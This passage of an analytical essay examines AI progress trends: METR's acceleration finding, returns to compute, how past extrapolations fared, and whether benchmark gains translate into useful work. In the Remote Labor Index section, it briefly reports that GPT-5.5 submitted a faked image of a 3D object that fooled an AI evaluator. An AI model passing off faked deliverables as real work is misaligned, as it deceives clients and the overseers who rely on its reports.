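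OpenAI's figures offer another test of METR's conclusion, because its researchers use models almost as good as Anthropic's. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026) examines figures that OpenAI published in November. Its researchers' use of coding tools had risen about tenfold since July and the code written per person about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's conclusion, because a company whose research had sped up so much would be expected to run many more experiments.

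The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. A shortage of compute could hold the number of experiments steady while AI helped researchers choose better ones. OpenAI's pretraining loss also began to fall much faster in 2026, although gw attributes that to delayed scaling.

Later scores should help distinguish between the explanations. If Anthropic's speed-up came from adopting large-scale RL, its pace should level off at the new rate and eventually slow as further RL becomes more expensive. If AI-assisted research is the main cause, the pace should keep rising as models improve, and other developers with comparable models should speed up too.

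### Faster progress and the return to compute

If the yearly gain doubles, the return to compute could have doubled, stayed the same or fallen. Suppose a developer's models gained 7 points per year while its training compute tripled each year, and then began to gain 14 points per year. The table shows the change in the return to compute for three possible rates of compute growth during the faster period.

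| | Compute growth per year | Gain per year | Gain per tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3× | 7 points | 14.7 points |
| After, with compute growth unchanged | 3× | 14 points | 29.3 points |
| After, with faster compute growth | 9× | 14 points | 14.7 points |
| After, with much faster compute growth | 30× | 14 points | 9.5 points |

If compute grew ninefold per year, the developer moved along the same curve twice as fast. If it grew 30-fold, progress still sped up, but each tenfold increase in compute produced about a third less improvement.

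METR's finding on compute puts Anthropic closest to the row with unchanged compute growth. But according to METR, methods were also improving much faster than before, so we can't conclude that the return to compute doubled. A model trained with the old methods might have gained just as little from extra compute in 2026 as in 2024.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster the methods must have improved. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. In terms of effective compute, progress is the sum of growth in training compute and growth in efficiency, both measured in tenfold steps per year. If compute supplied a share s of the old growth and hasn't sped up, then doubling the total requires efficiency to grow faster by a factor of

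(2 − s) / (1 − s)

This is 2.5 if compute supplied a third of the old growth and 3 if it supplied half, matching the ends of Cotra's range. Cotra then uses a wider range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Finding more efficient methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Making discoveries two to three times as fast would then require four to nine times as much effective labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times.

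The agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the speed-up researchers need depends strongly on the assumed importance of labour. If efficiency has to grow 2.5 times as fast, they need a speed-up of 3.7 times when the rate of discovery grows with labour to the power 0.7, but 21 times when the power is 0.3. People's impressions of their own productivity are also a weak check on a calculation with such a wide range.

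### How past extrapolations fared

Most forecasts from these trends extend a straight line. The forecaster chooses a scale on which past progress looks steady, such as the ECI or the logarithm of the time horizon, and reads off when the line will reach a chosen level.

Extrapolating from record-setting reasoning models would have predicted ECI scores well over the past year. By August 2025, six reasoning models had set records, most recently GPT-5. A line fitted to those six rises by 14 points per year and reaches 162.1 on 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which scored 162.5. This test slightly favors the method because it uses scores that Epoch AI later recalculated with more benchmarks.

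Extending the Rosetta Stone trend of Ho and colleagues gives a similar result. Their rate of 0.55 units per year is equivalent to about 12.5 ECI points per year, judging by the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5 on both scales. At that rate, the best score would have risen from GPT-5's 150 to about 160.5 by the same date. Their robustness checks gave rates of 0.43 to 0.64 units per year, which imply a score of roughly 158 to 162. Fable 5 scored just above this range.

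A forecaster who relied on the older trend, for non-reasoning models, would have done much worse. That trend line reaches only about 144 in June 2026, more than 18 points too low. Fitting the line more carefully would not have revealed that developers were about to introduce a different kind of model.

The time horizon has the same weakness. The next table projects from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes in February 2025 at two doubling rates and compares the results with METR's later estimates.

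| Model | Forecast, doubling every 7 months | Forecast, doubling every 4 months | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 1 h 26 min | 2 h 8 min | 2 h 17 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 2 h 2 min | 3 h 58 min | 4 h 49 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 2 h 35 min | 6 h | about 12 h |

The seven-month trend was based on six years of data, but gains outpaced it within months of its publication. The four-month trend did better, but METR derived it partly from models in the table, so it is expected to fit those. The alternative analyses described earlier put Opus 4.6 at 7 to 9 hours, which is much closer to the forecast.

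Individual forecasters have mostly underestimated progress. The post *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* attacked people who extended METR's line to predict very capable AI before 2030. Its writer added in 2026, "It looks like I was wrong!" Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster who had expected progress in 2026 to be slightly slower than in 2025 now expects it to be decidedly faster. The forecaster had expected models to handle easy-to-check software tasks about four times longer than those in METR's collection, but they handled tasks about 20 times longer.

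These cases all come from one period, in which RL worked better than many people had expected, so they don't show that forecasts will keep turning out too low. A slowdown would make forecasts too high. Epoch AI's trend line reaches about 169 in early December 2026, with a 90% prediction interval of 165 to 175 for the next record-setting model. By mid-August, the line stood at 164.5 and no model had beaten Fable 5, so the best score was 2 points below the trend but still within the interval.

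Forecasts several years ahead depend much more on the choice of curve than short-term forecasts do. Suppose an index starts at 150 and follows either 150 + 14t or 150 + 12t + 2t², where t is the time in years. During the first year the curves differ by at most half a point, far less than the error in a typical ECI score. They differ by 12 points after three years and by 40 after five. Epoch AI could not choose among several accelerating curves in its study for the same reason.

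Cotra considers what happens if the acceleration compounds because better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. A naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year. But this forecast extends an acceleration that METR has measured over one year at one company, and that could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It also depends on AI continuing to increase the pace of progress, which public evidence can't yet distinguish from a one-time change.

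### If compute grows more slowly

All these extrapolations assume that whatever drove past progress will continue, including the rapid growth of compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) examine what happens if it doesn't, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute and on the quality of algorithms, and spending on compute also drives algorithmic progress, for example by paying for experiments. In simplified form:

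g_h = β(g_C + g_A)

g_A = k·g_C

Here g_h, g_C and g_A are the growth rates of the time horizon, training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and β and k are constants. Substituting the second equation into the first gives g_h = β(1 + k)g_C. The time horizon's growth rate is therefore proportional to that of compute, so if compute growth halves, time horizon growth halves too.

Forecasts depend heavily on the assumed link between compute and algorithms. Suppose that time horizons double every four months, that compute and algorithms have each supplied half of that growth, and that compute growth then falls by half. The table shows how long horizons would take to grow from 12 hours to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work.

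| Assumption | Doubling time | Time to reach one month of work |
|---|---|---|
| Compute growth doesn't slow | 4 months | 15 months |
| Compute slows, algorithms continue at the old pace | 5.3 months | 20 months |
| Compute slows, algorithms slow in proportion | 8 months | 30 months |

The slowdown costs 5 months if algorithms improve independently of compute and 15 months if they depend on it entirely.

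Whitfill, Snodin and Becker applied their model to OpenAI's projection of its compute, which grows more slowly in later years. Under that projection, language models would reach a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than if the trend simply continued. The delay is longer for more distant milestones, because the gap between the two paths widens with every year of slower growth.

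The argument for proportional growth relies on time horizons and compute having grown at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Time horizons have since grown faster than the seven-month trend. If compute growth has not sped up by a similar factor, the proportion no longer holds. The model also assumes that AI will not improve algorithms fast enough to sustain progress without more compute. METR's assessment bears directly on that assumption, because METR found that the pace of Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled without faster growth in training compute.

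But the assessment doesn't refute the model. If AI-assisted research needs a lot of compute, a slowdown in spending would slow algorithmic progress too, and forecasts that extend the pace of 2026 would overestimate future gains.

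## Do benchmark gains carry over to useful work?

Benchmark gains partly carry over to useful work. Professionals seem to work faster with models that took more compute to train, and AI agents now complete far more paid freelance projects than they did a year ago. But scores on automatically marked tests usually overstate how much finished work a model can deliver. This is true of every generation, and there is only weak evidence that it makes newer gains worth less than older ones.

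### Giving professionals better models

The economist Ali Merali ran two experiments that measured the return to compute in working time instead of test scores. In the first, reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), Merali gave 300 professional translators either one of 13 language models or no AI. The largest model had a little more than 100 times the training compute of the smallest. The translators worked on short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, and three experienced translators graded each result on a seven-point scale.

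Translators took ten minutes on average per text without AI and just under seven with it. Among those with a model, each tenfold increase in training compute saved 51 seconds, or 12.3% (95% confidence interval about 5% to 20%), and raised the grade by 0.25 points. The time saved depended heavily on the translator. Those who had been slow on a first text without AI saved 21.1% per tenfold increase, while the faster half saved 4.9%.

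Even if each tenfold increase in training spending saves 12.3% of users' working time, the return per dollar falls. Suppose a developer raises its spending on a training run from $100 million to $1 billion, and each user works 1,000 hours a year at $40 an hour. The saving is worth $4,920 per user per year, so the savings of about 183,000 users would cover the extra $900 million within a year. The next tenfold increase costs another $9 billion and saves slightly fewer hours, because less working time remains, so covering it within a year would take the savings of about 2.1 million users.

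The 13 models differed in more than compute, and the analysis did not adjust for their release dates, so the 12.3% probably includes some benefit from better training methods. In a second paper titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) tried to separate the effect of compute from that of better training methods. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks that took about 26 minutes, such as revising a report, either with one of 13 models or without AI. Task time fell by about 8% for each year of model progress and by about 6% for each tenfold increase in compute. Training compute grew about sixfold per year, so added compute reduced task time by 4.8% per year. Merali attributes 56–58% of the progress to compute and the rest to algorithms.

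Compute's share of the progress is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of a tenfold increase in compute runs from a 16% saving to a 6% loss, so compute could account for none of the progress or all of it. The two estimates also come from different groups of people. The yearly figure includes people without AI, whom Merali treated as if they had a model from November 2022, so it partly measures the benefit of having any AI.

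### When people limit the gain

Merali also asked graders to mark the models' own answers to the tasks that required only analysis and writing. People without AI averaged 3.5 out of 7 on these tasks.

| Who did the work | With weaker models | With the strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 3.3–3.7 | 5.0–6.0 |
| Person using the model | about 4.3 | about 4.3 |

Grades for the models' unaided work rose by 0.51 points per tenfold increase in compute, but grades for the work people produced with them did not rise. People improved the weaker models' drafts and made the strongest models' drafts worse. A benchmark would therefore have shown a substantial return to scaling on these tasks that an employer would not have seen in the quality of the finished work.

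The translators' grades did improve with larger models, so this isn't a general rule. An employer could also recover the lost quality by telling staff to edit less. But people can limit the value of a better model in other ways. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents there were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. If nobody has time to check the extra output, a more capable model may add little until the company reorganises its work.

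### Paid freelance projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could complete whole freelance projects without human help, using people only to judge the results. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page describes 240 self-contained projects in 23 fields, including software, architecture and video animation, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, the projects came from 358 verified freelancers on Upwork, and the median project took a person 11.5 hours.

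An agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver finished work. A human evaluator compares the agent's work with the professional's and decides whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The Center for AI Safety, which created the index with Scale AI, tried using AI evaluators instead, but they overestimated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted a faked picture of a 3D object, and an evaluator could detect the fake only by opening the 3D file.

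The October 2025 scores below come from the United Nations University article *Beyond the Hype*, the July scores from 新智元, and the November scores from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Published | Agent or model | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 | 1.7% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% |
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
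| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

If all 240 projects counted, the best result rose from 6 completed projects to 99 in about a year.

Better models produced only part of this rise. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours per project and more than 30 professional programs, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. A second agent criticised each draft as a demanding client might, and the first agent revised it. The spending limit per project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. Running an older model in the new set-up would show how much of the gain came from these changes.

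The best rate rose by about 14 points in the eight months before Fable 5's release in June and by 25 points in the five months after it. Progress roughly tripled in points per month but hardly changed in log-odds, at about a quarter of a unit per month in both periods. The apparent acceleration could therefore be the middle of an ordinary S-curve. A slow start is also to be expected if a single serious mistake ruins a project, because small gains in reliability then matter most on long jobs.

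The next table compares GPT-5 and Fable 5 on this index and on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

| Test | GPT-5 | Claude Fable 5 | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65% | 95.0% | 30 | 2.3 |
| Remote Labor Index | 1.7% | 16.1% | 14 | 2.4 |

The gain on freelance work was half as large as the gain on the coding benchmark in percentage points, but almost equal to it in log-odds, so the coding benchmark did not exaggerate progress by the second measure. This comparison is rough because on each test the two models ran in different harnesses.

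A high score on one test of professional work doesn't guarantee a high score on another. Opus 5.5 scores 73.5% on APEX-Agents, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, but completes only about a fifth of the Remote Labor Index projects. APEX-Agents covers banking, law and consulting, while the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects include animation and 3D design, which require an agent to operate graphical programs and judge what it sees. 新智元 reports that, outside fields such as programming, projects that take people longer are not reliably harder for AI. A longer time horizon on software tasks is therefore not enough to infer a higher automation rate.

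Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although two of the six lead the Epoch Capabilities Index. This result is useful to an employer deciding whether to rely on a model. It is less useful for measuring the returns to scaling, because if every model fails, the pass mark doesn't show how much closer the newest ones came.

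### Code that passes the tests but fails review

In a real software project, a maintainer must also approve a fix before merging it into the main version. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 fixes that five AI models had written for 95 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The problems came from three software projects that the maintainers help to run. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each fix.

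Maintainers can disagree about what is good enough, so METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% approval rate gets an adjusted score of 50%. METR counted any fix that failed the benchmark's tests as rejected.

After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 points lower with maintainers than on the tests (standard error 2.7 points). Maintainers would not have merged about half of the fixes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected fixes did not solve the problem or broke other code, and others were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. METR also calculated time horizons from the results. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions.

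The models had only one attempt, while a human developer can usually revise a fix after feedback, so METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Tests written to check one particular change may also reject other valid solutions, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns. When METR's maintainers looked at a small sample of fixes that had failed the tests, they found a valid one for only 1 of 27 problems, and correcting for this hardly changed the results.

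Such a gap can affect the return to scaling in several ways. Suppose three generations, each with ten times the compute of the one before, pass 40%, 60% and 80% of the tests.

| Generation | Passes the tests | Merged, if the gap is always 24 points | Merged, if maintainers always accept half | Merged, if they accept 50%, then 45%, then 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 16% | 20% | 20% |
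| Second | 60% | 36% | 30% | 27% |
| Third | 80% | 56% | 40% | 32% |

With a fixed gap, each generation still gains 20 points. If maintainers always accept half, each generation gains 10 points, so the return is lower but steady. The return diminishes only in the last column, from 7 points to 5.

METR found that the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points per year more slowly than the test scores, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When it included only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points per year, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three software projects, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores.

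These results could be explained by maintainers rejecting the same share of every model's passing fixes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30 of the 95 problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 15 months later, passed on 63, a rise of about 28 percentage points per year. If maintainers had accepted half of each model's passing fixes, the share of problems with an accepted fix would have risen by about 14 points per year. The gap between those two rates is larger than the one METR measured, so the data don't show that newer models' passing fixes were less acceptable than older models'.

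The gap can still mislead someone who compares just two generations. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the number of fixes that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60, but maintainers accepted hardly any more. From Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, the number that passed rose by only three, yet the code improved noticeably, and by more than in the first step. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and as of mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes* included no repeat of the study with later models.

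### A growing chasm?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. They point to their own tests of whether agents can do open-ended AI research, in which expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote. If the gap is growing, gains on conventional benchmarks increasingly overstate gains in useful work, and returns to scaling could be falling on open-ended tasks even while they hold steady on those benchmarks.

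The evidence that a gap exists between benchmark scores and useful work is much better than the evidence that it is growing. The rejected papers, Hong's tests and METR's merge study all show that models fall short of professional standards, but the first two provide little evidence about the trend and the third is too imprecise to establish one. The Remote Labor Index provides some evidence against Kapoor and colleagues' claim that the gap is growing. GPT-5 scored 63 points lower on it than on SWE-bench Verified, and Fable 5 scored 79 points lower. For Fable 5.2 the difference can't exceed 59 points, because no model can score above 100% on SWE-bench. Measured in points, the gap grew and then shrank, partly because SWE-bench scores were already near the maximum.

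However, the brief for a freelance project states what the client wants, while a researcher has to decide which question is worth asking. Models could be catching up on commissioned work while falling behind on research. The recent acceleration in benchmark scores was concentrated in mathematics and programming, which fits this view. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their open-ended tests as models improve. If they keep the tasks and the standard of review the same, the results would show whether the gap is widening.

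### What demand for a model shows

Some people look to the market instead, because they expect customers to pay for a better model if the improvement is useful. In October 2026, The Information's *Leading-Edge AI Models Are Losing Their Allure With Developers* reported that models with a lead in intelligence were gaining less developer traffic from it than in late 2025.

Software developers also make heavy use of cheaper models on OpenRouter, a service that connects them to about 400 models. *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?* (Selland, 2026) tests the idea that leading models now offer more performance than most customers can use. It reports that about 80% of OpenRouter's traffic went to models that cost less than $1 per million input tokens, and 3.3% to those that cost $5 or more. Tunguz calculates in *Model release exhaustion* that the six most popular models deliver about 77% of the best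 models' performance at 2.5% of Fable 5's price.

Traffic is weak evidence about what scaling does to ability, because it depends on price and speed as well as on how good a model is. O'Shei (2026) points out in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task to achieve its leading score on the Artificial Analysis index. A company that sorts customer emails has no reason to pay for that if a cheap model already sorts them correctly, even if Fable 5.2 is much better at harder work.

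Token counts also give little weight to expensive uses. If models in Selland's cheapest group averaged 30 cents per million tokens and those in the most expensive group averaged $8, customers would spend slightly more on the most expensive group, despite its 3.3% share of the traffic. Many large customers buy directly from developers, so their use doesn't appear in OpenRouter's figures.

A lead can also lose its commercial value because competitors improve. If every developer's next model gains ten points from ten times the compute, the return to scaling is unchanged, but the leader's advantage does not grow. If smaller models become good enough for most jobs, perhaps by learning from larger ones, traffic will move to them even though scaling helped make them good. That shift could reduce the leading developer's financial return on a training run while the technical return stayed the same.
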